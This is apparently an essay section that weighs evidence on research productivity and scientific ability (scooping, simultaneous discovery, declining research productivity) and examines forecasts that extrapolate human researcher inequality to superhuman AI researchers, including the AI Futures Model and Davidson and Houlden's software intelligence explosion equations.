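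Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what happens to scientists when another team publishes the same result first. They studied structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in the shared Protein Data Bank, which can keep them confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore use its records to identify teams that had independently finished work on the same protein before either result became public.

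The losing teams received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. In the 2023 version of the paper, Hill and Stein reported that these teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Scientists in a survey guessed that losing would reduce a project's citations by 59%, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

Very little would have been lost without the winner of these races, because another team had already solved the structure and nearly always published it. Yet the winner's citation count looks the same as that of a scientist with no rival, and the loser's is only a fifth lower. Adding up citations therefore credits each team with nearly the full value of the same discovery. Racing may also have made the work worse, since teams in the most competitive races deposited their results about two months sooner and at lower quality.

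Protein structures are an extreme case, because everyone knew which proteins were important and what a solution would look like. Most major advances, by contrast, required someone to recognize that a question was worth asking. Even in structural biology, these races took place in an earlier period. Since July 2021, researchers have been able to look up structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold without running experiments (Hill and Stein 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

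### When "simultaneous" means ten or twenty years

Many famous cases of scientists independently making the same discovery turn out to involve different discoveries. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn examined a dozen scientists who had supposedly discovered the conservation of energy independently in the mid-nineteenth century. He concluded that they had mostly found different pieces of what later became a single theory. Without one of them, the others might not have found the missing piece.

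Other discoveries counted as simultaneous were made years apart. Darwin worked out natural selection in 1838 and Wallace did so in 1858, but their names appear together because Darwin waited 20 years to publish. Newton developed calculus about ten years before Leibniz. These examples still support the view that someone else would eventually have made the discovery. But a decade or two is a long time if each generation of scientists builds on the last, and a list that records only whether there was a second discoverer does not distinguish a delay of that length from one of two months.

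Discoveries can also be delayed for a long time when nobody is competing to make them. For example, a list of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person or group) would never show the 25-year delay in using CRISPR for gene editing.

### Who would have made the discovery instead?

If average scientists would soon have found what leading ones did, the returns to research ability look low. If only other leading scientists could have found it, the returns may be high even though no individual is indispensable. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of mediocre people. In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole called this the Ortega hypothesis and tested it on citations in physics. They found that even physicists who wrote minor papers relied disproportionately on the work of a small, eminent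 group. The Coles suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on articles and conference papers from 2003 across the sciences. If Ortega was right, highly cited and moderately cited papers should rely equally on earlier work of medium impact. The "Newton hypothesis", named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, predicts instead that highly cited papers cite earlier highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers do. They found this pattern in every field they examined.

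Both tests count only the help that authors acknowledge in their reference lists. A biologist may depend on a colleague's software, purified chemicals or failed experiments without citing a paper about them. Scientists also copy references from other papers, which favours papers that are already famous. A widely cited paper may have appeared a month before a nearly identical one. The evidence against Ortega describes reasonably well whose papers other scientists use. It is much weaker support for the Coles' suggestion about reducing the number of scientists, which also assumes that funders can tell in advance whose work will matter.

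### What a delay implies for a superhuman researcher

The short gaps between rivals' discoveries are little evidence about the value of ability, because the rivals are usually about equally able. Suppose two laboratories would solve a problem in 24 and 25 months. Without the winner, the solution would have come one month later. But if both laboratories had been half as fast, it would have taken 48 months, so their shared ability saves two years. Simultaneous discovery shows that a leading scientist often has a close substitute. An AI researcher much better than any human would have no close substitute except other copies of itself.

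Short delays can also add up. If each of 20 discoveries depends on the one before and a better researcher saves a year on each, the last arrives 20 years sooner. Human scientists seldom build such a lead because their rivals read the published result and can start on the next problem at the same time. An AI that was consistently faster could stay ahead at every step, unless experiments or something else limited the speed of progress.

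If a superhuman researcher finds an idea that no human would ever reach, the researcher's counterfactual contribution is the idea's entire value. The historical record can't show how many such ideas exist or what they are worth, because it contains only ideas that humans have reached. The evidence on deaths and scooping therefore weakens the claim that famous scientists were individually indispensable much more than it weakens the claim that a superhuman researcher would be.

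Research that is far ahead of its field can go unused for decades. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists did not rediscover them until 1900. Biologists gained little from his 34-year lead because hardly anyone used his work in the meantime. A superhuman researcher could avoid part of this problem by building on its own results, and people can adopt a drug that passes a clinical trial without understanding how its inventor thought of it. An idea that humans could neither follow nor test would be much harder for them to use.

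## Falling research productivity and what it implies

The last step of the inference requires research ability to increase faster than new ideas become harder to find. American research effort is more than 20 times what it was in the 1930s, yet technology improves no faster. If research has become that much harder, even a superhuman researcher might add little to growth.

### How economists measure the decline

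*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 10,000, research productivity has fallen by 90%.

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending, which also covers equipment and materials, by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such men earn an average of $100,000 counts as 100 "effective researchers". The 2017 working paper version argues that this also adjusts for talent, because less able researchers earn less and therefore add less to spending.

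Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort at chip companies and their equipment suppliers grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold under narrower and broader definitions of chip research.

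Research productivity has also fallen for crops. Yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew between 6-fold and 24-fold depending on the crop, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in more than 85% of the publicly traded firms they examined, and in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, where they measured it by the reduction in deaths.

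Research productivity could fall in every one of these fields without falling overall, if researchers kept opening new fields. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the entire American economy. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more labour and capital can't explain. Research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounted for less than a factor of two of this fall, and increased effort accounted for the rest. The effort figure is rough because it includes spending on software, books and films.

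The decline in research productivity depends on measuring progress in percentages. A chip researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971, but doubling a chip's transistor count also required adding millions of times as many. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are still a reasonable choice for measuring living standards, because a gain of $1,000 a year matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one.

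### A gain in level and a lasting acceleration

Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity in the American economy halves every 13 years (quoted in Warsh, *The great productivity stagnation*). If every researcher suddenly became ten times as effective, the gain would be about 3.3 doublings, enough to offset about 43 years of decline (3.3 × 13). During that time, the country could keep growing at its usual rate without increasing research effort. After that, it would need more researchers or another gain.

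The other rates of decline give different answers.

| Area | Average fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve | Years of decline that a tenfold gain offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded firms | about 10% | 7 years | 23 |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 10 years | 34 |
| US economy | just over 5% | 13 years | 43 |
| Crop yields | about 5% | 14 years | 46 |

The country could also use the whole gain at once. Growth would then start at ten times its old rate, but researchers would use up the easier ideas faster. If the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how far technology has advanced, and research effort stays constant, growth would return to its old rate after about 17 years. By then technology would have advanced as far as it would have in 43 years at the old pace. Growth would continue to slow after that.

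A permanent gain in effectiveness therefore produces a temporary burst of growth and a lasting increase in the level of technology. The size of the increase depends on how quickly progress makes further progress harder. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, 2024) reports an estimate, based on Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide data, which implies that a 1% advance in technology lowers research productivity by about 3.1%. At that rate, a tenfold gain in effectiveness eventually makes technology 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and a hundredfold gain makes it about 4.4 times as advanced.

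Chips are very different on this measure. Transistor counts grew about three-million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold, so each 1% increase in transistor counts lowered research productivity by only about 0.2%. If that relation continued, a tenfold gain in research effectiveness would eventually multiply transistor counts by more than 100,000, although physical limits would probably prevent this. Chip research became harder quickly mainly because chips improved so quickly, so the annual rate of decline in research productivity is a poor guide to the value of better researchers.

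If research effort stays constant, researchers' effectiveness must double every 13 years to keep economic growth at its historical rate, and faster than that for growth to accelerate. Models in which AI improves AI describe a possible source of such repeated gains, but differences between human researchers at one time do not show whether that source exists.

Those differences do suggest how large a single gain might be. If each SD of ability multiplies contributions to growth by 1.4 to 1.9, as it seemed to multiply physicists' career citations, raising every researcher's ability by three SDs would multiply their effectiveness by 2.7 to 6.9, enough to offset 19 to 36 years of declining research productivity.

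### Harder ideas

In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum proposed a simple explanation for the decline. In his model, researchers draw ideas at random from a distribution, and an idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. After 1,000 draws, the next has about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, and after a million draws, the chance is about one in a million. Productivity falls in the model because the standard to beat rises, even though researchers are as able as before and each idea is as easy to draw.

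How much each new best idea improves on the previous one depends on the upper tail of the distribution of ideas. If the tail follows a power law, the average improvement is a constant percentage, so growth can stay constant as long as the total number of draws grows exponentially. If the tail is exponential, each new best adds the same absolute amount on average, which is a shrinking percentage. If the distribution has a maximum, progress eventually stops. Steady growth in the United States alongside rapidly rising research effort is consistent with a power law. But, as with the distribution of scientists' output, the data cannot show the tail's shape beyond the best ideas found so far.

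Kortum's model also implies that the gain from a superhuman researcher depends on whether it produces ideas faster or produces better ones. With a tail exponent of 3.1, which reproduces the economy-wide estimate, a researcher who draws ideas ten times as fast eventually makes the best idea 2.1 times as good. If the researcher's ideas are instead ten times as good on average, with the same shape of distribution, the best idea becomes ten times as good. Achieving that through speed alone would take about 1,260 times as many draws. Paper counts mostly reflect the number of draws, while citations also reflect their quality.

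The essay *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), in the magazine *Works in Progress*, argues that researchers may instead have become worse at searching. It suggests that universities reward citations more than useful results, that scientists spend up to half their time on grant applications, and that fewer geniuses now go into research. The essay doesn't estimate how much of the decline these problems explain. If scientists lose half their working time to grant applications, recovering it would double their output, reversing one of the more than five halvings in a 41-fold decline. An AI that didn't apply for grants could avoid this loss without being more able than a human scientist.

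### Longer training

As knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers also has more to learn before it can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. Researchers must study for longer or specialize more narrowly, and specialists need colleagues to cover what they don't know. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams.

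Longer training alone can explain little of the decline. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 works 35 years instead of 40, a loss of one eighth. Narrow specialization could reduce productivity much more, because a chemist who knows no statistics may miss an idea that combines chemistry and statistics. Nobody has measured this effect precisely enough to say how much of the 41-fold fall it explains.

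AI seems better placed to remove this cause than any of the others proposed. A company can train one model on the literature of every field and then copy it, while every human has to learn from scratch. Studies of unequal productivity among human researchers probably underestimate the gain from this breadth of knowledge, because humans differ much less from each other in breadth than they would from such a model.

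### Less able researchers on average

Unequal ability may also explain part of the decline. The number of American researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able people were already in research, this expansion must have lowered researchers' average ability.

Ekerdt and Wu showed why dividing spending by the average wage does not correct for a decline in researchers' average ability. Suppose ten researchers earn $100,000 each, and their employer hires ten more who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Spending rises from $1 million to $1.5 million, and the average wage falls to $75,000. Dividing spending by the average wage gives 20 researchers, but their combined ability equals that of only 15 of the original ones. Bloom and colleagues had acknowledged that the growth of college education could bias their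 wage measure. They obtained similar results by dividing by economic output per person instead, but that does not account for researchers' ability either.

In Ekerdt and Wu's model, each person has three abilities: a general one useful in any graduate job, one specific to research, and one specific to other graduate work. People first decide whether college is worth its cost. Graduates then choose between research and other work based on pay and other attractions. When college becomes more worthwhile, people with less general ability enrol, and some of them become researchers.

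Nobody observes these abilities directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred them from pay. If newer graduates are much less able than earlier ones, graduates' earnings should become more unequal as the number of graduates grows. Earnings did become more unequal between 1960 and 2017, with the variance of their logarithm rising by 0.21 among researchers and 0.24 among other graduates.

Job changes provide further evidence about marginal researchers, because people who are nearly as well suited to other work are the most likely to switch. In the July 2026 version, researchers who were about to leave research earned about 5% less than those who stayed, after adjustment for gender and race. Graduates in other jobs who were about to enter research earned about 13% more than those who stayed in other jobs. This suggests that marginal researchers are less able than typical researchers but more able than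 the typical graduate in other work.

The July 2026 version estimates that researchers' average ability fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. The estimate was 60% in a May 2024 draft and 49% in the November 2024 version, and has shifted as the model and data have changed. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college. The share of graduates who went into research declined, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

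The log-normal distribution shows how the expansion of college could have such a large effect. In the November 2024 version, the logarithm of general ability has an SD of 1.335 across the workforce, so a graduate who is one SD higher is 3.8 times as productive. The share of workers with degrees rose from 10.5% in 1960 to 37% in 2017. With this spread, the top 10.5% of workers are on average 5.1 times as able as the whole workforce, and the top 37% are 2.3 times as able. Average ability among graduates therefore falls by about 55%. Graduates' share of the workforce rises 3.5-fold, but their share of its total ability rises only 1.6-fold.

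Ekerdt and Wu conclude in their current abstract that, after adjustment for ability, the decline in research productivity is half of what earlier work documented. Suppose that research productivity fell sixfold and average ability fell by half. A researcher of constant ability would then achieve a third as much as before, rather than a sixth as much, as the unadjusted figures imply. But a sixfold fall is about 2.6 halvings, and the fall in ability explains only one of them, or about 39%, so most of the decline would still need another explanation.

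The distinction affects long-run forecasts because a fall in average ability ends when the share of people in research stops rising, whereas a growing shortage of easy ideas would continue. In the November 2024 version, separating the two causes raised the predicted long-run growth rate of income per person by a factor of 1.85.

Several other kinds of data are consistent with the fall in ability. Young American scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in a survey that began in 1979, while other workers' scores changed little. Among patents granted in the same year, those by inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those by inventors who started in the 1980s, though Ekerdt and Wu caution that this gap could partly reflect the newer inventors' inexperience.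 They also cite a Danish study in which doctoral students' average IQ dropped substantially after an expansion of doctoral places in 2002.

The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the entire rise in graduates' earnings inequality to differences in ability, but changes in pay setting or in the demand for particular skills could have contributed. If the rise due to ability were 10% smaller in both groups, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15% smaller. Researchers' earnings in 1960 were also much more unequal in the November 2024 model than in the survey data, with a variance of 0.345 against 0.204, although surveys tend to miss the highest earners. The model measures the ability that employers pay for, which may differ from the ability to make discoveries.

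If Ekerdt and Wu are right, part of the fall in research productivity is evidence for high returns to research ability, because hiring less able researchers can lower average output only if ability matters. In an extreme case, a field triples its staff by adding people who discover nothing. It makes the same discoveries as before, so its research productivity falls by two thirds even though ideas are no harder to find. Replacing the new staff with people as able as the original ones would triple its output. An AI company would not face this form of diminishing returns, because every copy of a model is equally able.

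### Disruptive papers

Some researchers have used citations to look for the decline. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents had become less disruptive over time. On their measure, a paper scores 1 if none of the later papers that cite it also cite its references, which suggests that it made earlier work obsolete, and −1 if all of them do. Average scores fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in the fields they examined.

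Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that errors in the data had produced much of this decline. A paper whose references are missing from the database automatically receives the maximum score of 1, because the calculation finds no later papers that cite those references. Missing references are more common in older records. Suppose 30% of one decade's papers lack references, compared with 3% in a later decade, and all other papers score zero. The average score falls from 0.30 to 0.03, a 90% decline, with no change in the science. Holst and colleagues found that the decline largely disappeared when they removed papers without recorded references. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for the problem.

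The dispute matters less for the returns to research ability than its prominence suggests. Citations are an imperfect measure of disruption, since a new paper may cite an older one out of courtesy or to satisfy a reviewer, and citation habits have changed greatly since 1945. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed roughly constant while the total grew. If that is correct, the falling average resembles the dilution in Ekerdt and Wu's model. It suggests that several times as many researchers now produce no more breakthroughs than the smaller number did before, but it does not show that the best researchers achieve less than they used to.

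### Patents and economic growth

Other economists doubt that research is the problem. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth. Ideas could be as plentiful as ever while regulation, weak competition or slow adoption keeps them from raising output.

Fort and colleagues therefore measured the two stages separately, linking patents to census records for all American private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell among publicly traded firms, as earlier studies had found, but rose among firms as a whole. The number of patents per dollar that later inventors built on also rose. According to Asterisk, which used an earlier draft, breakthrough patents per dollar tripled.

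They also estimated how a firm's patents change with its research spending. In the late 1970s, 1% more spending was associated with 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s with 0.48% more. These figures imply diminishing returns within a firm, since at the later rate ten times the spending is associated with only about three times the patents. But they show no sign that additional spending has become less effective.

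In the second stage, firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken over time either. The growth in sales per worker that patents could not explain declined after about 2002. The Asterisk essay attributes this decline to markets, noting that less productive firms have gained market share at the expense of more productive ones. If so, superhuman researchers might produce many more inventions without a proportional rise in living standards, unless they also found better ways to bring inventions to market.

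However, these results contradict Bloom and colleagues less than the title suggests, because the two groups measure research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues use new patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth per researcher. Adding 100 patents to a stock of 1,000 increases it by 10%, but adding 100 to a stock of 10,000 increases it by only 1%. In Fort and colleagues' own data, growth in sales per worker depends on the percentage growth of the patent stock. Patents contributed a fairly steady amount of growth over the period while research spending tripled, so steady growth still required more spending even though each dollar bought more patents.

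Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence is strong against the claim that researchers are running out of things to invent, but weaker against the claim that a constant amount of research no longer sustains a constant rate of growth. The second claim is the one that matters for the last step of the inference.

### Whether the decline contradicts high returns to research ability

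Research productivity can fall sharply over time while the returns to research ability, which are measured by comparing researchers of different ability at the same time, remain high. If every problem becomes ten times harder, a researcher who was five times as productive as a colleague may still be five times as productive, with both making a tenth as much progress. The decline alone therefore cannot show that a superhuman researcher would be only slightly better than a human one.

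Rising difficulty could even increase the advantage of ability if, as in Shockley's model, a researcher must succeed at every step of a project. A researcher with a 90% chance of success at each step is about three times as likely to complete a ten-step project as one with an 80% chance, and more than ten times as likely to complete a 20-step project. If a field's remaining problems have more steps, the field would then look less productive, and ability would matter more in it.

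The returns to research ability would instead fall if progress came to depend more on equipment. Particle physicists, for example, cannot replace data from a larger accelerator with better reasoning. If most of the additional research effort since the 1930s went into experiments that every researcher needs, regardless of ability, these returns may have fallen along with research productivity. Bloom and colleagues' data can't settle this, because their measure of research effort, the number of "effective researchers", combines spending on salaries and equipment.

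The evidence on falling research productivity therefore counts more against forecasts of lasting acceleration than against forecasts of a large initial gain. Making every researcher ten times as effective could produce about four decades of ordinary technological progress in less than two decades, if experiments, equipment and adoption kept pace. Growth would then return to its old rate unless researchers became more effective again or their numbers grew faster.

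## Forecasts that extend the human range to superhuman AI researchers

Several forecasters think AI could repeatedly make research more effective by doing AI research itself, since each improved model would be a better researcher than the last. To estimate this effect, they need to know how much faster research goes when the researchers are better. They have no superhuman researchers to measure, so they estimate how much the best people at AI companies contribute and extend the trend.

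### Surveys of AI researchers

One widely used estimate comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone is as good as the company's best researcher and one where everyone is as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first version. The median was 3.25 times for differences in research taste alone.

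A real company already employs some top researchers, so staffing it entirely with them would gain less. Kokotajlo and Lifland placed the actual staff halfway between the two imaginary companies on a logarithmic scale, which is their own assumption rather than a survey answer. The gain is then 2.5 times, the square root of 6.25.

The question is a good one because it asks about the pace of a whole company. This avoids the duplication in counts of papers and citations, which can credit several people with the same discovery. The answers are weak evidence, though, because nobody has seen a company of either kind, and a respondent who thinks of a brilliant colleague may mistake some of that colleague's luck for ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected an answer of about four.

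An earlier survey suggests that the form of a question can easily change a respondent's answer threefold. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that 30 AI copies of each colleague were working 30 times as fast. When asked directly how much AI progress would speed up, they gave answers from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. They also estimated the gains from specific improvements, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts. Multiplied together, those gains averaged 14 times. The survey was about more and faster researchers, however, not better ones.

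### Pay and the superstar effect

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salaries as evidence that top researchers are much better than their colleagues. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay, from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a superstar at a leading company. But small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay.

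The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that several less able people cannot replace one better person. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, or about 1%, and received far more than 1% more attention than the runner-up. Two slightly slower runners could not together have beaten him. Pay is more equal where one person's work reaches only one client at a time. Epoch AI reports that actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

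AI research meets both conditions. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from its models, and one candidate would make them 0.3% more valuable than the next-best candidate would. The better candidate is worth an extra $30 million a year. The company can't get the same benefit by hiring several cheaper people if it has too little computing power to test all their ideas. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar chooses experiments so well that three of the ten teach the company something, compared with two for a very good researcher. Hiring more very good researchers wouldn't raise that number above two.

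The superstar in this example is 1.5 times as effective, whatever the difference in pay. Top researchers may also earn more because they know a rival's secrets or manage large teams. A hundredfold pay gap is therefore weak evidence of a hundredfold ability gap. But it doesn't show that the ability gap is small, because skills that multiply together would also produce a heavy-tailed distribution of pay. The second condition gives some support to the view that returns to research ability are high. If companies pay so much because additional ordinary researchers can't replace an excellent one, then better AI researchers could achieve things that more copies of an average one could not.

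### From three standard deviations to nine

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the calculations behind *AI 2027*. In this model, the rate of research equals the number of experiments times research taste, which determines how much researchers gain from each experiment. Taste follows a log-normal distribution among a company's human researchers. Someone at the 99.9th percentile, about three SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5, roughly the cube root of 3.7.

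The model then applies the same multiplier to AI. In the model, a "superintelligent AI researcher" is one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If the best human is three SDs above the median, this AI is nine SDs above it. Its taste is about 50 times the median researcher's (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7) and 14 times the best human's (3.7 × 3.7). The model also caps taste, which would reduce these figures somewhat.

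On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion is nine SDs above the median. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so no human data can test the figure of 50. The model's definition relies on an imagined, unlimited supply of researchers from parallel Earths.

The AI Futures Project checked the assumption within the human range by surveying 12 people. If each SD multiplies taste by the same factor and the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median taste, a researcher at the 90th percentile should have 1.7 times the median. The survey answers fitted this pattern well. The value of one SD between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times its average value between the median and the top, or 0.95 times if the best researcher is the best of 100. This mildly supports a constant multiplier among humans, though the answers are a few people's impressions of their colleagues.

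The next table shows several estimates extended in the same way. For the two survey answers, the best researcher is assumed to be three SDs above the median.

| Basis of the estimate | One SD | Three SDs | Nine SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists' citations and Olympiad scores, low estimate | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 21 times |
| Physicists' citations and Olympiad scores, high estimate | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 320 times |
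| Eight AI company researchers, taste only | 1.5 times | 3.25 times | 34 times |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | 1.5 times | 3.7 times | 51 times |
| Eight AI company researchers, all skills | 1.8 times | 6.25 times | 240 times |
| Raw output counts with a logarithmic SD of 1.5 | 4.5 times | 90 times | 730,000 times |

The last row treats every difference in output, including those due to luck or staff, as a difference in ability. The forecasters' own figures are far lower, partly for that reason and partly because research taste is only one part of research ability, and the model counts coding separately.

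AI companies hire from the top of the field, so their researchers differ less than researchers in general. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. At three times, the best company researcher would have about 11 times the taste of the worldwide median (3 × 3.7). If that person is one in 100,000 worldwide, or 4.3 SDs above the median, each worldwide SD multiplies taste by about 1.8. The model's "1.5 times per SD" therefore refers to an SD within a small elite. It is reassuring that this figure is close to the estimates from physicists and Olympiad contestants, but each of these groups has a different SD.

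Small differences in the multiplier per SD become large when compounded over nine SDs. A multiplier of 1.9 gives a result 15 times as large as a multiplier of 1.4, and this comparison assumes that the multiplier stays constant above the human range.

The model may also underestimate how much a company's best researchers already contribute. It averages taste over all researchers, so a company's overall taste is only about 1.1 times the median, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by 3.4. But top researchers often set the direction for everyone else. If they already raise the company's taste halfway from the median to the best on a logarithmic scale, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in *AI 2027*, the gain is only 1.9 times. The model's developers have agreed that a different way of averaging would be better.

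### When improvements in taste sustain themselves

A researcher with 50 times the median research taste would provide a large one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, better taste must improve AI fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. The AI Futures Project calls this continued acceleration a taste-only singularity, because it would happen without more computing power or better coding.

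The model measures AI progress by effective compute, which is the computing power used to develop an AI multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. In its median case, each doubling of effective compute raises the AI's taste by about 19%, but the next doubling then needs about 24% more research effort to take the same time. The added difficulty slightly outweighs the gain in taste, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, which draw the uncertain quantities at random from a range, the gain in taste outweighs the added difficulty and the doublings become faster.

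Inequality among human researchers directly affects this forecast. The model estimates how many human SDs an AI gains as effective compute grows, then uses the human distribution to convert those SDs into useful research. If the best human had about 5.3 times the median researcher's taste instead of 3.7, with all else equal, the median case would change from slowing down to speeding up. The eight-person survey gave 3.25 for taste alone and 6.25 for all skills, so the available evidence allows either result.

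### Davidson and Houlden's equations

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden approached the same question through the amount of research that past improvements in AI software have required. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begin at the point when AI can do all the research at an AI company. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each is as capable as the human but thinks 30 times as fast. The initial gain therefore comes from numbers and speed, and greater ability matters only later. Their model has three equations:

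dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

In the first equation, dS/dt is the rate at which software improves. In the third, d is a constant. The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting speed, and the other symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| S | Level of AI software; a doubling is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers | grows over time |
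| L | Amount of thinking that the AI researchers do | proportional to S |
| C | Computing power for experiments | constant |
| R | Research input, which combines L and C | grows with L |
| α | Importance of thinking relative to experiments | 0.5 |
| λ | Returns to parallel work; below 1, people working at the same time partly duplicate or obstruct each other | 0.6 |
| β | Speed at which improvements become harder to find | 0.25 |

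If the software doubles, there is twice as much thinking, but the computing power for experiments stays the same and some of the parallel work is redundant, so progress speeds up by a factor of only 2^(αλ), or 2^0.3, which is about 1.23. Further improvements also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β, or about 1.19. The speedup is slightly larger than the slowdown, so the next doubling takes about 3% less time.

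Davidson and Houlden summarize this contest with r = αλ/β, which is 1.2 at their median estimates. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Every doubling multiplies the time for the next one by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = αλ.

They estimate that software recently doubled about every three months and that, in their median case, fully automated research makes it improve eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes about 11.4 days. The second takes 11.0 days if r is 1.2 and 13.1 days if r is 0.6. Even with r at 0.6, progress is initially much faster than before automation, so an r below 1 does not rule out a substantial burst.

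If r stayed at 1.2, doubling times would shrink so quickly that software would become infinitely good within about 11 months. Since this is impossible, the model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling, until r reaches zero at an assumed limit on software. In the median case, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit, and progress then starts to slow. Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These figures assume that computing power does not grow.

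### How evidence about human ability enters the estimate of r

Davidson and Houlden reach the median of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate from past research on computer vision, which suggests that software efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They double this figure because better software also makes AI more capable, and they judge a more capable researcher to be more useful than a second copy of the old one. They then raise it by 45% to include improvements made after a model's main training. Finally, they reduce the result from about 4 to 1.2 to account for limited experiments, a fixed stock of hardware and progress nearing its limits.

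The doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Because the later adjustments are all roughly proportional, a factor of 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5. Without the capability adjustment, r would be about 0.6. Evidence that better human researchers achieve more is therefore one of the main reasons the model predicts acceleration at all.

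Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency alone, putting it between 1 and 2, and they consider it fairly likely that r exceeds 1 even without gains in capability. But this estimate leaves out the three reductions they apply to their main figure. Applying them in the same proportion would give an r of 0.3 to 0.6.

Davidson uses an example to explain the link to human ability. Suppose that a researcher one SD better than another is as useful as three copies of the weaker one, and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that every further SD also multiplies the pace by 1.5, so nine SDs would multiply it by about 38. Taken literally, this implies that enough average researchers could match any genius. The model also assumes that adding copies helps without limit. Davidson accepts that both assumptions are unrealistic, but he hopes that they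 roughly cancel out.

Davidson's own cross-check suggests considerable uncertainty. The model's median settings imply that ten times as much effective compute makes researchers progress four times as fast. He then combined the 6.25-fold difference from the *AI 2027* survey with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a better one, which gave a speedup of only 2.2 times. After a thousandfold increase in effective compute, the gain would be 64-fold at the higher rate and 11-fold at the lower one. Davidson acknowledged that he might have given too much weight to improvements in capability.

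### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

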